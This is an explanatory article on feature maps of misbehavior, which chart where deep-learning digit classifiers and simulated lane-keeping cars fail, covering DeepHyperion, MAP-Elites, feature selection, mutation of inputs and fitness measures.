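# Feature maps of misbehavior for deep-learning driving and perception systems

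## What a feature map of misbehavior shows

A feature map of misbehavior charts the conditions under which a deep-learning system fails. Deep learning means training a many-layered neural network on examples. Researchers have mostly mapped image classifiers and networks that steer a simulated car from camera pictures. Each axis is a property of the test input that a person can understand and a program can measure, such as the number of turns in a road or the thickness of a pen stroke. The axes divide the possible inputs into cells, and each cell holds the input on which the system behaved worst, out of all those tried with roughly those properties. A search program fills the map by generating inputs and running the system on them, hundreds or thousands of times.

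### Why test accuracy is not enough

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, and a tester can read them. A neural network learns its behavior from training examples, so nobody can predict what it will do by reading its source code (Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues, 2021, *Efficient and Effective Feature Space Exploration for Testing Deep Learning Systems*). Developers instead hold back part of their data as a test set, run the trained network on it and count the right answers. One much-studied classifier of handwritten digits gets 99.8% of its 10,000 test images right, which leaves about 20 wrong. The percentage would be the same whether all 20 had faint strokes or had nothing in common.

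The 20 images are a small sample for a developer to draw a pattern from. The test images also come from the same collection as the training images, so a handwriting style that is rare in one set is probably rare in the other. In *DEEPHYPERION*, the slides for a conference talk, Riccio, Gambi and colleagues (2021) ask how a system will behave on data beyond its original dataset. A high score on the original dataset is weak evidence about that behavior.

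Driving scores have the same problem. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) reported that a steering network built at NVIDIA drove by itself about 98% of the time on a typical trip in New Jersey, excluding lane changes and turns onto other roads. For simulated drives, they counted six seconds of lost autonomy each time the car strayed more than a meter from the lane center, so ten such events in 600 seconds gave a score of 90%. The score would be the same whether all ten happened on the same kind of sharp left bend or were scattered over straight roads.

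Testers have also adapted code coverage, a measure of how much of a program's code a set of tests runs, to neural networks. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's units that the tests push above some level of activation. Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021) object in *DEEPHYPERION* that a coverage report doesn't give developers enough information to see which property of an input might have caused a failure.

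### Three ways to test a lane-keeping car

In one example, a neural network has to keep a simulated car in the right-hand lane, and each test is one road. A simple generator makes the road by placing ten control points, each 25 meters from the last and at a random angle to the previous stretch, and drawing a smooth curve through them. The network then drives the road in the simulator, which takes minutes.

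In random testing, the tester draws many such roads, has the car drive them all, and uses the results only at the end. The share of failed roads is then an unbiased estimate of how often the car fails on roads from that generator, which the cleverer methods don't provide. But the generator determines which roads get tested, so if it seldom produces a road with one hairpin and no other turns, the car will seldom drive one. Rare, severe failures are also hard to find by chance. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, note that the chance of drawing the most extreme case at random usually shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows, and even this simple kind of road takes eight or nine angles to describe.

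Worst-case search uses each result to choose the next test. For example, it might take the road on which the car came closest to the edge of its lane, shift one control point, and keep the new road if the car comes even closer. Evolutionary algorithms do this with a whole population of roads at once. They can find failures that random sampling would miss, but Zohdinasab (2024) explains in *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems* that the solutions may end up crowded into a small part of the input space. A search that finds early on that the car fails on hairpins may go on to produce many more hairpins. AsFault, a road generator, pursues a single objective. To reduce crowding, DeepJanus also rewards differences among the tests it finds, and it looks for pairs of similar roads where the car succeeds on one and fails on the other, but neither tool has to cover every kind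 of road.

Illumination search aims to find the worst road of each kind. The tester first picks the axes of the map, such as the sharpness of the sharpest bend and the number of turns. The search then compares each road only with others in the same cell, which bend as sharply and turn as often, and keeps the worst one found. A gentle road on which the car drifted a little can therefore stay in the map even though the car did far worse on hairpins. The map also shows the kinds of road on which even the worst known example was harmless. In a small example map from Zohdinasab and colleagues, the car went astray on roads with sharp curves regardless of how many turns they had. Testing only hairpins could not have shown this, because it also requires roads without sharp curves for comparison.

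Part of the testing budget goes to regions where nothing fails. Because the search looks for failures in every cell, the share of its tests that fail does not estimate how often the car would fail in use.

Some early evidence on breadth comes from outside driving. Mouret and Clune searched for small neural networks that could recognize patterns on an eight-pixel "retina", and mapped them by connection cost and modularity. They gave each method the same number of evaluations and ran it 20 times. Their own algorithm, MAP-Elites, filled the most cells of the map. Random sampling came second, ahead of an ordinary evolutionary search for the single best network, probably because that search kept breeding from the best networks it had found and so stayed close to them. Mouret and Clune called these data preliminary, and the task is much simpler than driving. Still, the result is a reason not to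 assume that a search that is better at finding failures is also better at finding different ones.

### A map with sixteen cells

Riccio and colleagues, whose tool DeepHyperion brought illumination search to this kind of testing, illustrate the idea with a four-by-four map of handwritten fives. The horizontal axis is discontinuity, the total distance between the separate pieces of a broken pen stroke, and is labeled 0, 10.3, 20.7 and 31.0. The vertical axis is boldness, the number of light pixels (those with a brightness above 127 on a scale from 0 to 255), and is labeled 3, 54, 105 and 156. The digits are light on a dark background and each image has 784 pixels, so a digit at the lowest boldness label has almost vanished.

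A cell is one combination of the two ranges. A thin five drawn in one unbroken stroke belongs in the bottom left corner, and a thick five in several scattered pieces belongs near the top right. Many different fives can belong in the same cell, so the search chooses among them using a number called fitness. For the digit classifier, fitness is the network's confidence in the correct digit minus its highest confidence in any wrong digit. If the network gives one five a confidence of 0.60 for "5" and 0.30 for "6", the fitness is 0.30 and the network has classified the image correctly. If another five in the same cell gets 0.45 for "5" and 0.50 for "6", its fitness is −0.05 and the network has misclassified it. Lower fitness means the system did worse, so the search keeps the second image and drops the first.

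A filled cell is one for which the search has generated at least one input, whether or not the classifier labeled it correctly. A mapped misbehavior is a cell that contains at least one input on which the system failed. If a search fills 14 of the 16 cells, and six of these contain a misclassified five, the map has 14 filled cells and six mapped misbehaviors. A cell with 200 misclassified fives counts the same as a cell with one, because the count is meant to measure how many kinds of failure the search found, not how many near-copies of each.

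The two remaining cells are harder to interpret. Mouret and Clune give two reasons why a cell can stay empty. Either no input has that combination of properties (a perfectly straight road cannot contain a hairpin), or such inputs exist but the search never produced one. An empty cell alone does not show which reason applies, and it does not mean that the system passed.

In the published example, the classifier could not handle thin strokes, which fill the bottom row of the map, and it also had trouble with bold strokes that were moderately broken. Zohdinasab and colleagues suspect that some of the bold failures occur because part of a thick five closes into a circle, which can make it look like a six or a nine. A developer can use such a description to decide, for instance, to look for more thin handwriting to train on. However, a mapped misbehavior shows only that a search for failures found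 at least one input with those properties that the system gets wrong. Determining whether the system fails on most such inputs takes more data than the single image kept.

### The two systems under test

Most of the evidence on feature maps comes from two systems. One is a digit classifier for MNIST, a standard set of grayscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The classifier is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image to detect local patterns, and its design comes from the programming library Keras. Zohdinasab and colleagues trained it with the default settings, making 12 passes through the training images in batches of 128. The trained network has 99.8% test accuracy. It fails a test when it gives its highest confidence to the wrong digit.

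The second system is a car in BeamNG, a driving simulator whose research version grew out of a commercial game. The car's network follows DAVE-2, the NVIDIA design that Bojarski and colleagues described, which turns camera pixels directly into a steering command without a separate step for finding lane markings. NVIDIA trained the original on human driving, with about 72 hours collected by March 2016. The BeamNG network instead learned to reproduce the steering angles of the simulator's autopilot, which computes the ideal angle from the exact shape of the road. The car's camera recorded the training images while the autopilot drove at up to 25 kilometers per hour. The test roads are flat and have two lanes, with grass on either side, and the weather is always clear.

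The trained network had a mean squared error of only 0.0000431 on recorded images, but this is not enough to show that the car will stay in its lane. When the network is driving, each steering command changes the next camera image, and Zohdinasab notes that single prediction errors then lose much of their meaning. The studies therefore judge the whole drive. At each moment they take half the lane width and subtract the car's distance from the lane center, and the road's fitness is the smallest value during the drive. If the car's greatest distance from the center of a four-meter lane is 1.5 meters, the fitness is 0.5. If it is 2.1 meters, the fitness is −0.1, and a negative value is a failure.

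This is a fairly lenient standard. The car's position is that of its center of mass, so a car with two wheels over the line doesn't fail until roughly half of it has left the lane. NVIDIA's simulated tests counted an intervention when the car was one meter from the lane center, regardless of where the line was.

The published accounts of the driving network differ in some details. The first DeepHyperion paper reports 30 training roads and its successor reports 20. Both report 4,600 passes through the training data, while Zohdinasab reports 200 with the same final error. The first paper also describes DAVE-2 as three convolutional layers followed by five fully connected ones, apparently swapping the two numbers, since NVIDIA's own paper gives five and then three. These differences don't change what counts as a failure, but the released code is a better starting point than the text for rebuilding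 the network.

Both networks are small by the standards of 2026. DAVE-2 has about 250,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The tutorial *Example CNN ConvNet* builds another Keras-style classifier for MNIST digits with 34,826. Large current models have billions. Small systems suit this research because a search has to run many tests, and each test takes only milliseconds for the classifier and minutes for the car. However, the results describe small networks on simple inputs, and how far they apply to larger systems is an open question.

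### Where the idea came from

Mouret and Clune introduced MAP-Elites in April 2015 as a general design tool, not a testing method. One of their examples was a search for the fastest possible robot at every combination of height and weight. The name is short for "multi-dimensional archive of phenotypic elites". The elites are the best designs found so far, one for each cell, and the search makes new candidates by altering them.

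By then, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) had already used the algorithm in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* to evolve images that vision networks confidently mislabel. Their map had one cell for each label, and each cell kept the image that the network assigned to that label with the highest confidence. With an MNIST classifier, fewer than 50 generations produced, for every digit, images that the network labeled with at least 99.99% confidence but that looked nothing like digits to people. A network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder to fool with images built pixel by pixel. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the classes was only 21.59%. When Nguyen and colleagues switched to an encoding that favors regular patterns such as symmetry and repetition, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

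Those experiments showed that a network could give confident wrong answers for nearly every class it was trained to recognize. They could not show what kinds of real handwriting it would misclassify, because the cells stood for the network's answers rather than properties of the image. The images also weren't digits, so no label would have been right.

DeepHyperion, which researchers from Lugano and Passau presented in July 2021, starts from real digits or valid roads and alters them slightly, so that a correct answer should still exist. It then sorts them into the cells of a map by properties such as a digit's boldness or a road's number of turns. Robot designers had used this kind of search to find the best design in each cell, while DeepHyperion looks for the input on which the system does worst. Zohdinasab and colleagues describe it as the first approach to apply illumination search to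 the testing of deep-learning systems and to give developers such a map. The earlier image-breeding work used the network's list of labels as its cells. No such list existed for digits and roads, so the group had to decide which properties to use as axes and how to measure them.

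## Choosing the features and measuring them

A property of an input can serve as an axis only if people can understand it, a program can compute it, and its value varies between inputs. Zohdinasab and colleagues looked for such properties by rating several hundred digits and roads by eye. They then searched for formulas that reproduced the ratings.

### The labeling procedure

The researchers themselves served as assessors, three of the four for digits and all four for roads. Each worked alone in a web application that showed one input at a time. The assessor entered tags, each with a feature name and a value, usually on a five-point scale, such as from −2 for a very thin stroke to +2 for a very thick one. The application listed the names already in use, which kept the vocabulary consistent, but assessors could add new ones. It showed roads from above, with small triangles marking the field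 of view of a car on the road. Under the procedure, assessors should also see the system's output, such as the predicted digit or the car's path, so that they can propose features of its behavior.

The work began with a pilot on 30 random MNIST images and 40 randomly generated roads. Each assessor rated 20 inputs, which gave every digit and every road two independent ratings. The assessors then met to reach consensus on ratings that differed by more than one point. They ignored smaller differences, such as "very low" versus "low". If two raters could not settle a case, the others decided it. The assessors could also add features that everyone had overlooked, which is how digit rotation entered the list.

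After the meeting, the assessors rated the main sample of 600 digits (200 per assessor) and 400 roads (100 per assessor), with one assessor rating each input. Including the pilot, they rated 630 digits and 440 roads.

Two ratings on the five-point scale counted as agreeing if they were at most one point apart. This is lenient, since two people picking at random would agree 52% of the time. In the pilot, agreement was 100% for the boldness and discontinuity of digits and between 87.5% and 95.8% for the road features, but only 66% for the smoothness of digits. Each input in the main sample had a single rater, so nobody can check whether raters would have agreed there too.

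The sample also limits which features assessors can notice. Every road was flat and clean, in clear weather, so no assessor could have proposed worn lane markings or a low sun as a feature. Zohdinasab and colleagues acknowledge in their paper on DeepHyperion-CS, a later version of the tool, that the features' relevance depends on the assessors' domain knowledge and on how representative the rated data are.

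### From ratings to metrics

For each feature, the researchers tried several metrics and kept the one with the highest Pearson correlation with the human ratings, provided the correlation was statistically significant (p < 0.05). Pearson correlation is 1 or −1 when two quantities follow a straight line exactly, and 0 when they have no linear relation.

| Feature | Metric | Agreement in pilot | Correlation with ratings |
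|---|---|---|---|
| Digit boldness | Luminosity | 100% | 0.67 |
| Digit discontinuity | Moves | 100% | 0.90 |
| Digit rotation | Orientation | not measured | 0.43 |
| Digit smoothness | Average angle | 66% | 0.05 |
| Road smoothness | Minimum radius | 95.8% | 0.58 |
| Road smoothness (later version) | Maximum curvature | 95.8% | −0.60 |
| Road complexity | Turn count | 87.5% | 0.63 |
| Road orientation | Direction coverage | 89.5% | 0.66 |

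As in the four-by-four map of fives, luminosity is the number of light pixels, and "moves" is the total distance between the pieces of a digit. To find the pieces, a program first traces the image into curves. Orientation is the slope of a straight line fitted through all the pixels that are not black.

These metrics differ a good deal in quality. The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in the ratings that a straight-line formula accounts for, is 81% for moves but only 18% for orientation. Two digits far apart on the rotation axis may therefore look about equally tilted to a person. The later paper lists 100% agreement for rotation, but the assessors had not rated rotation in the pilot, so the figure refers to their agreement at the meeting on what rotation means.

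The assessors disagreed about the smoothness of digits, and the metric for it did not match their ratings. The metric was the average angle of the Bézier curves, the short curve segments that describe the digit's outline, and its correlation with the ratings was 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero. No formula can closely match ratings that are inconsistent. Averaging may also have weakened the correlation, because the assessors had decided that the presence of sharp angles mattered most, and one sharp corner changes an average only slightly. The researchers dropped the feature, so none of their digit maps has an axis for it.

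Turn count is the number of places where a road's direction changes by more than 5 degrees from one segment to the next. Direction coverage is the number of 10-degree compass sectors, out of 36, that the road's segments point into, so a straight road scores 1.

The original metric for road smoothness was the minimum radius of curvature. A program draws a circle through every three consecutive points of the road and takes the radius of the smallest, which belongs to the sharpest bend. DeepHyperion-CS (Zohdinasab et al.) replaced this with maximum curvature, which is one divided by that radius. The correlation barely changed in size, though its sign flipped because high curvature means a road is not smooth. The paper made the switch to improve resolution, since the radius varied widely among gentle roads, which seldom trouble the car.

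Suppose an axis for bend radius runs from 0 to 400 meters in 25 equal cells. Bends of 10 and 15 meters then share the first cell, while bends of 200 and 400 meters are 12 cells apart. If the axis instead shows curvature, from 0 to 0.1 per meter in 25 equal cells, the two sharp bends are eight cells apart and the two gentle ones are in neighboring cells. The curvature axis gives the map more detail for sharp bends, where failures are more likely.

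A high correlation with the ratings shows that a metric tracks what the assessors had in mind, but it is not evidence that the feature is related to failure.

### Structural and behavioral features

All of these are structural features, which a program can compute from the image or road before the system runs. Behavioral features describe what the system did with the input. Zohdinasab and colleagues took two behavioral features for the car from an earlier study of driving quality by Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella, so neither went through the labeling procedure.

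Steering variation is the standard deviation of the steering angles recorded along the road. It is close to zero when a car holds one angle through a long curve and high when the car keeps swinging between left and right. The researchers treat it as a measure of passenger comfort. Mean lateral position is the average distance between the center of the car and the center of its lane, and they treat it as a measure of safety.

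A structural map is easier to act on than a behavioral one. A developer can collect more roads with sharp bends, but cannot select in advance roads on which the steering will vary, because that depends on the network. A road also keeps its position on a structural map when the network changes. On a behavioral map, the same road may move to another cell because retraining has made the steering steadier, which makes maps from before and after harder to compare. However, a behavioral feature can group roads that look different but cause similar driving problems.

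Another problem with mean lateral position is that it overlaps with the definition of failure. Failure depends on the car's greatest distance from the lane center, which is never smaller than the average distance. Every drive with a mean lateral position above half the lane width is therefore a failure by definition. Below that value, drives with a high average usually have a high maximum too. If a map with this axis clearly separates failures from passes, part of the separation arises because the axis measures nearly the same thing as the failure criterion.

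The published description of mean lateral position is also inconsistent. The definition implies that a high value means the car drove far from the lane center, but Zohdinasab and colleagues associate a lower value with driving closer to the lane margins when they discuss their results. Readers of those maps should check which end of the axis represents driving near the margins.

### Grid size and the number of axes

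To place an input, a program multiplies each feature value by a scaling factor and rounds down:

x = ⌊α · f⌋

Here f is the feature value, x is the cell number, and α is the desired number of cells divided by the range the tester expects. If the tester expects values from 0 to 2 and wants 100 cells, α is 50, and an input with the value 0.73 goes into cell 36. Values outside the expected range extend the map.

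The factor stays fixed during the search because changing it would move the cell borders, and the program would have to keep every input in memory and recalculate which was the worst in each cell. Maps from different runs can therefore have different sizes. To compare them, the researchers rescale them to a common grid that spans the smallest and largest values found in any run of any tool, with up to 25 cells on each axis.

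Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb, based on experience, of more than 25 cells per axis to separate failures from correct behavior. In a coarser map, hairpins on which the car fails may share a cell with milder bends that it handles. A finer map has fewer inputs in each cell. Two axes of 25 cells already give 625 cells, while the ten-hour simulation budget in their driving experiments allows only 300 two-minute drives.

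The grid also affects the main count of failures. If a tester doubles the number of cells along each axis, the failures in one cell can spread over four, so one mapped misbehavior can become four even though the car drives no worse. Counts from two tools are comparable only if both use the same grid.

Each additional axis multiplies the number of cells by 25, from 625 with two axes to 15,625 with three and 390,625 with four. The algorithm can handle this, but people can't easily read a map that large, and tests run in a driving simulator would fill only a tiny part of it. Zohdinasab and colleagues used pairs of features throughout.

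The papers tested all three pairs of the three digit features. Citing the cost of simulation, they tested only some of the ten possible pairs of the five road features, five in the first paper and three in the second. The second paper presents its three as including a pair of structural features, but each pair it lists (mean lateral position with steering variation, mean lateral position with turn count, and steering variation with maximum curvature) has at least one behavioral feature. Neither paper's experiments used direction coverage, although it had passed the labeling procedure.

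### When no axis measures the cause

Suppose a car leaves its lane only on right-hand bends. A road and its mirror image have the same minimum radius, the same turn count and practically the same direction coverage, so none of the structural axes separates right-hand bends from left-hand ones. The search would find a failing road in nearly every cell where roads have sharp enough bends, and a developer could easily conclude that the car can't handle bends in general.

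The main risk of choosing features in advance is that the tool might not identify failures that don't align with them, which Zohdinasab and colleagues list among the limits of their study. The problem comes from the search algorithm, MAP-Elites, which relies on predefined features. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025), a paper on a related search method, describes this reliance as a limitation wherever good features are not obvious. Some researchers have responded by taking the features from a neural network.

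### Choosing features by how well they predict failure

Another response is to start with many candidate features and keep those that best predict failure. *Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features* (Neelofar and Aleti, 2022) does this by applying instance space analysis, a method from research on optimization problems, to two collections of simulated tests with known results. One had 28,946 traffic scenarios for Apollo, Baidu's open driving platform, with 61 features such as the car's initial speed, the color of the traffic light and the distance to the nearest obstacle. The other had 1,808 roads for the driver that comes with the BeamNG simulator, with 15 features of the road's shape.

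The selection works as follows:

1. Put all features on a common scale. Remove those that nearly duplicate another feature and those that barely correlate with the test result.
2. Sort the remaining features into clusters that rise and fall together. The distance between two features is 1 − |ρ|, where ρ is their correlation.
3. Pick one feature from each cluster, in every possible combination, and compress each combination to two coordinates.
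4. Train a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict the test result from those coordinates. Keep the combination with the lowest error.

The method then draws a flat picture of all tests, using only the selected features. If F holds the features of the tests and Y their results, the coordinates are Z = AF, and an optimizer chooses the matrices A, B and C to minimize

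‖F − BZ‖² + ‖Y − CZ‖²

The term with F is small when a test's features can be recovered from its position, which keeps similar tests close together. The term with Y is small when the position also predicts the result, which tends to put safe tests at one end of the picture and unsafe ones at the other.

Ten of the 61 traffic features remained after selection, as did three of the 15 road features: the median angle of the turns, the number of right turns and the length of the road. Roads with more right turns failed more often. DeepHyperion's structural metrics could not have revealed this because they ignore the direction of a turn. Some traffic features mattered only in combination. Hard braking was associated with collisions when the light was green or there was no light, but it appeared safe at a red light, where the other cars had already slowed or stopped.

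To test the selection, Neelofar and Aleti compared classifiers trained on the chosen features with classifiers trained on random ones. The chosen features did better, though random ones did fairly well too. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of predicted failures that are real with the share of real failures that the classifier predicts, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. On the traffic scenarios, the random forest scored 0.870 with the chosen features and 0.781 with random ones. On the roads, it scored 0.774 with the chosen features and 0.675 with random ones, in a harder test where the training and test roads came from different generators.

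Neelofar and Aleti also estimated how much of the possible feature space the tests had reached, which was 32.69% for the traffic scenarios and 50.01% for the roads. They took the extreme values of each selected feature, combined them in every way, and discarded the combinations that the correlations between features made unlikely. This helps distinguish impossible cells from untested ones, since both are empty on a feature map. However, the extremes and the correlations both come from the tests themselves, so a kind of road that no generator produced does not count as a gap.

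They criticize DeepHyperion because people have to rate inputs by hand for every feature, which does not scale to many features. The rating itself did not take that long. Zohdinasab reports up to one minute per image, so the 660 ratings of digits took at most 11 hours and the 480 ratings of roads at most eight. Once a metric has passed, a program computes it for every new input. Experts do more work inventing features and formulas for each new domain, and instance space analysis doesn't remove that work, because someone still has to supply the 61 or 15 candidate features.

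It also needs a large set of finished tests before it can start, while a tester can choose axes by eye before running any. Here too, a cause missing from the list of candidates stays hidden. The first step removes features that barely correlate with the result on their own, so it can discard one that matters only in combination with another. The axes of the final picture are weighted mixtures of all the selected features, so a position in it can't be read directly as, for example, "four turns, sharpest bend 15 meters".

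Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics*, applied the method to structural and behavioral features together. They took 6,122 tests, half of them failures, from a collection of more than 32,000 lane-keeping tests in BeamNG, and computed 19 features of each road and 181 of each drive. They kept ten features, five of each type. One was steering variation, which had a correlation of 0.39 with failure. Road length had the strongest correlation, −0.71, so tests on shorter roads failed more often. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues write that length does not directly influence how the car drives, so a feature can predict failure well without causing it.

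Their random forest reached an F1 score of 0.889 with the road features alone, 0.783 with the driving features alone and 0.936 with both. They propose using such classifiers to pick out dangerous tests without running them. Only the 0.889 applies to that use, because the driving features can only be measured by running the test. That score may overstate performance on new kinds of road, since the test roads were a random fifth of the collection that also supplied the training roads.

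The failing roads typically had a long straight followed by a sharp bend, so the car picked up speed and then had to steer abruptly. A road's maximum angle can't distinguish this pattern from a steady curve, and DeepHyperion's structural metrics don't record the order of a road's segments. Steering variation might reflect the abrupt correction, but a developer would still have to look at the roads to find out what caused it.

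Road length was the only structural feature that both analyses of BeamNG roads selected, which suggests that the selection depends heavily on the collection of tests. Both also studied the simulator's own driver, which has access to the shape of the road and does not rely on camera images, so the features that predict its failures may not be the right axes for a network like DAVE-2.

### Features for traffic scenes

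Traffic adds other vehicles, lights and signs, and there is no standard set of features for it. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) lists studies that measured the variety of their scenarios by vehicle speeds and the distances between vehicles, by the number of distinct failure types, or by neuron coverage.

*Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) adapts feature maps to roads with several self-driving cars. Its tool, EVITA, detects when a car replaces its planned path with a clearly different one and another car, a traffic light or a sign can explain the change. It then compares where the old and new plans would put the car at the same future moment. The map's two axes are the forward or backward shift and the sideways shift between those positions.

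Cavaleri and colleagues set the ranges from the size of cars and lanes, without any rating by hand. The axes span two car lengths (about 9 meters) and two lane widths (about 7.4 meters), each with ten cells and an extra one for outliers. Each cell counts how often a change of that kind occurred, instead of keeping the worst test. The map therefore measures the variety of interactions, whether or not they ended in a crash. As with roads, a grid with more cells registers smaller changes of plan, while one with fewer cells merges interactions that differ.

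A fine grid can also make failures look more varied than they are. *Dynasto* (2026), on a test generator for traffic scenes, describes two failures in which another car cuts in front of the tested one at slightly different sideways offsets. Features based on positions and speeds would separate them, although they are the same kind of failure. Dynasto converts each failure into a sequence of events with a plain meaning and groups failures with similar sequences. The threshold for removing duplicates still depends on human judgment, because it comes from about 100 scenarios that people selected as similar or distinct.

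Testers can also do without axes. *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (2026) measures the diversity of a collection of driving scenarios by combining the distances between them. The tester chooses a distance measure instead of features, and the paper compares different measures in its experiments. A developer can use the resulting number to rank two ways of sampling scenarios by diversity, but not to identify which scenarios cause failures.

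## Generating inputs and filling the map

Once the axes are chosen, a program has to generate digits or roads for as many cells as it can, and find one in each cell that the system handles badly. DeepHyperion does this by making small changes to existing inputs. It edits an input model, a short list of points from which it can redraw the digit or road, rather than the pixels of the image or the surface of the road.

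### Digits as outlines and roads as splines

A tracing program, Potrace, turns every pixel of an MNIST image black or white, removes specks and draws a smooth outline around the digit. The outline consists of Bézier segments, which DeepHyperion stores in SVG, a common file format for line drawings. Each segment has a start point P₀, an end point P₃, and two control points, P₁ and P₂, that pull the curve toward themselves. As t goes from 0 to 1, the curve passes through the points

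B(t) = (1−t)³P₀ + 3(1−t)²t P₁ + 3(1−t)t² P₂ + t³P₃

The program mutates a digit by moving a point. In their conference slides, Zohdinasab and colleagues show a segment that runs from (9.0, 20.85) to (11.70, 14.38). Its second control point, P₂, moves 2.12 pixels to the left, from (10.22, 17.30) to (8.10, 17.30). The weight on P₂ in the formula never exceeds 4/9, so no part of the curve moves by more than about 0.94 pixels. The example seems to be exaggerated for illustration, because in the experiments the program drew the size of each change from a range of 0.01 to 0.6. Moving a control point by 0.6 pixels shifts the curve by at most 0.27 pixels.

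Two graphics libraries then turn the new outline back into a grayscale image of the original size. Potrace traces the edges of a stroke rather than its centerline, so moving a point can change the stroke's thickness as well as bend it, which is useful for a map with a boldness axis.

DeepHyperion represents a road as a list of control points along its center line, ten in the experiments, and joins them with Catmull-Rom splines, which are smooth curves that pass through every control point. The stretch between two neighboring points depends only on those two and the next one on either side, so moving one point changes at most four stretches of the road.

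The size of a road mutation ranges from 1 to 6, presumably in meters. Neighboring points on a new road are 25 meters apart, so a single mutation can change the road's shape considerably. If three points lie on a straight line and the middle one moves 6 meters sideways, the line through them bends by about 27 degrees. If it moves 1 meter, the bend is less than 5 degrees.

The input model also limits what the search can find. Moving a road's points can't add a slope, a junction or a patch of fog, so every road stays flat and clear. Someone also has to write the input model. Zohdinasab and colleagues discuss two alternatives. Adversarial methods alter pixels directly, but they search for the smallest change that causes a failure and aren't designed to produce digits with different features. Generative neural networks can supply new images where no input model exists, as for real photographs,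 and a later tool mutates images with diffusion models. The quality of the generated images depends on the training data and on how well the network has learned from it.

### Which mutants are legal

Moving a point can leave the redrawn image identical to its parent or make a road cross itself, so DeepHyperion checks each mutant before running the system on it. If a mutant fails, DeepHyperion mutates the same parent again until one passes.

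For roads, the control points must differ from the parent's, the whole road must fit inside a square the size of the simulator's map, and the road must not intersect itself. The first paper, by Zohdinasab and colleagues, also requires the road to start and end at different points. None of these rules limits how sharp a bend can be.

For digits, the first version required the control points to stay inside the 28-by-28 grid and the mutant to differ from its parent. DeepHyperion-CS, the later version, also requires the Euclidean distance between each mutant and its seed, the original digit it descends from, to be above 0 and below 2. The paper doesn't give the pixel scale, but the limit makes sense only if the values run from 0 to 1. On that scale, turning four pixels from black to white, or changing 16 pixels by half the range, gives a distance of exactly 2, which is just too large.

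The limit keeps mutants close to real handwriting, though a mutated five may no longer look like a five. It also keeps all of a seed's descendants close to that seed, however long the search runs. Turning a thin five into a very bold one would change dozens of pixels, so the search has to start with some fairly bold seeds to fill the cells for bold digits.

### Measuring how close a test came to failure

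Most mutants of a clearly written digit are still easy for the classifier, so recording only right or wrong answers would give the search no basis for choosing among them. The search can instead compare them by fitness, which varies even among inputs that the system handles correctly.

The last layer of the digit classifier, called softmax, converts ten raw scores z₀ to z₉ into the confidences from which the program computes fitness:

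pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The confidences add up to 1, so the fitness, which is the confidence in the correct digit minus the highest confidence in any other digit, lies between −1 and 1. Suppose an image of a five gets 0.70 for "5" and 0.20 for "6", for a fitness of 0.50, and its mutant gets 0.52 and 0.41, for a fitness of 0.11. The classifier labels both correctly, but the mutant is much closer to being misclassified. If both belong in the same cell, the mutant replaces the original.

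The car's fitness is its smallest margin during the drive, min(w/2 − d), where w is the lane width and d is the car's distance from the lane center. If the car is 0.2, 0.9, 1.7 and 0.4 meters from the center of a 4-meter lane at four moments, the margins are 1.8, 1.1, 0.3 and 1.6 meters, so the fitness is 0.3 meters. A brief swerve to 1.7 meters gives the same fitness as a whole drive at that distance. The formula also doesn't account for the direction of the error, so drifting onto the grass counts the same as drifting into the oncoming lane.

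Both papers state that a mutant replaces the input in its cell if it has a higher fitness value, but both define fitness as a number to minimize, so a reimplementation should keep the input with the lower value. The wording may come from Mouret and Clune's original MAP-Elites algorithm, which maximizes performance.

DeepHyperion-CS also limits fitness to a minimum of −0.1, so any lower value counts as −0.1. If two images of the digit 5 belong in the same cell and would otherwise score −0.15 and −0.80, both score −0.1. The one that arrived first stays, because a new input must have strictly lower fitness to replace it.

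Zohdinasab and colleagues introduced the cap to find failures under many different conditions, rather than ever more extreme versions of known failures, and to keep the most extreme cases from dominating the search. With the cap, a cell keeps the first input that was bad enough, which may not be the worst one found there. The map's fitness values therefore don't distinguish a car that exceeded the limit by 10 centimeters from one that left the road altogether.

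### The search loop

The algorithm itself is short:

1. Start with an empty map.
2. Generate a pool of seeds, run the system on each, and record its features and fitness.
3. Select the most diverse seeds as the initial population.
4. Put each of them into its cell. If several belong in the same cell, keep the one with the lowest fitness.
5. Pick a filled cell at random and make a mutated copy of its input.
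6. Run the system on the mutant, and record its features and fitness.
7. Put the mutant into its cell if the cell is empty or if the mutant has a lower fitness than the input already there. Otherwise discard it.
8. Repeat from step 5 until the budget runs out, then return the map.

The settings differ greatly between the two systems because testing a drive takes much longer than testing a digit. Where the first DeepHyperion paper used different values, they appear in parentheses.

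| Setting | Digits | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 900 | 80 (40) |
| Initial population | 800 | 48 (24) |
| Size of a mutation | 0.01 to 0.6 | 1 to 6 |
| Budget per run | 1 hour | 10 hours of simulated driving |
| Runs per feature pair | 30 | 10 to 20 (10) |

The digit seeds are all fives from the MNIST test set, so the published digit maps show only how the classifier handles fives. Zohdinasab and colleagues report that other digits gave similar results but don't show them. The test set contains only 892 fives, so the 900 seeds must include repeats or come partly from elsewhere. The road seeds are random roads that pass the checks for legal mutants.

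To pick diverse seeds in step 3, the program measures the Manhattan distance between them on the map, which is the number of columns between two cells plus the number of rows. For example, cells (2, 3) and (5, 1) are 3 + 2 = 5 apart. The program starts with a random seed and keeps adding seeds that are far from those already chosen. This makes little difference for digits, where it keeps 800 of the 900 seeds, but for roads it keeps only 48 of the 80.

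If the seeds count toward the budget, testing those 80 roads uses more than a quarter of the roughly 300 two-minute drives it allows.

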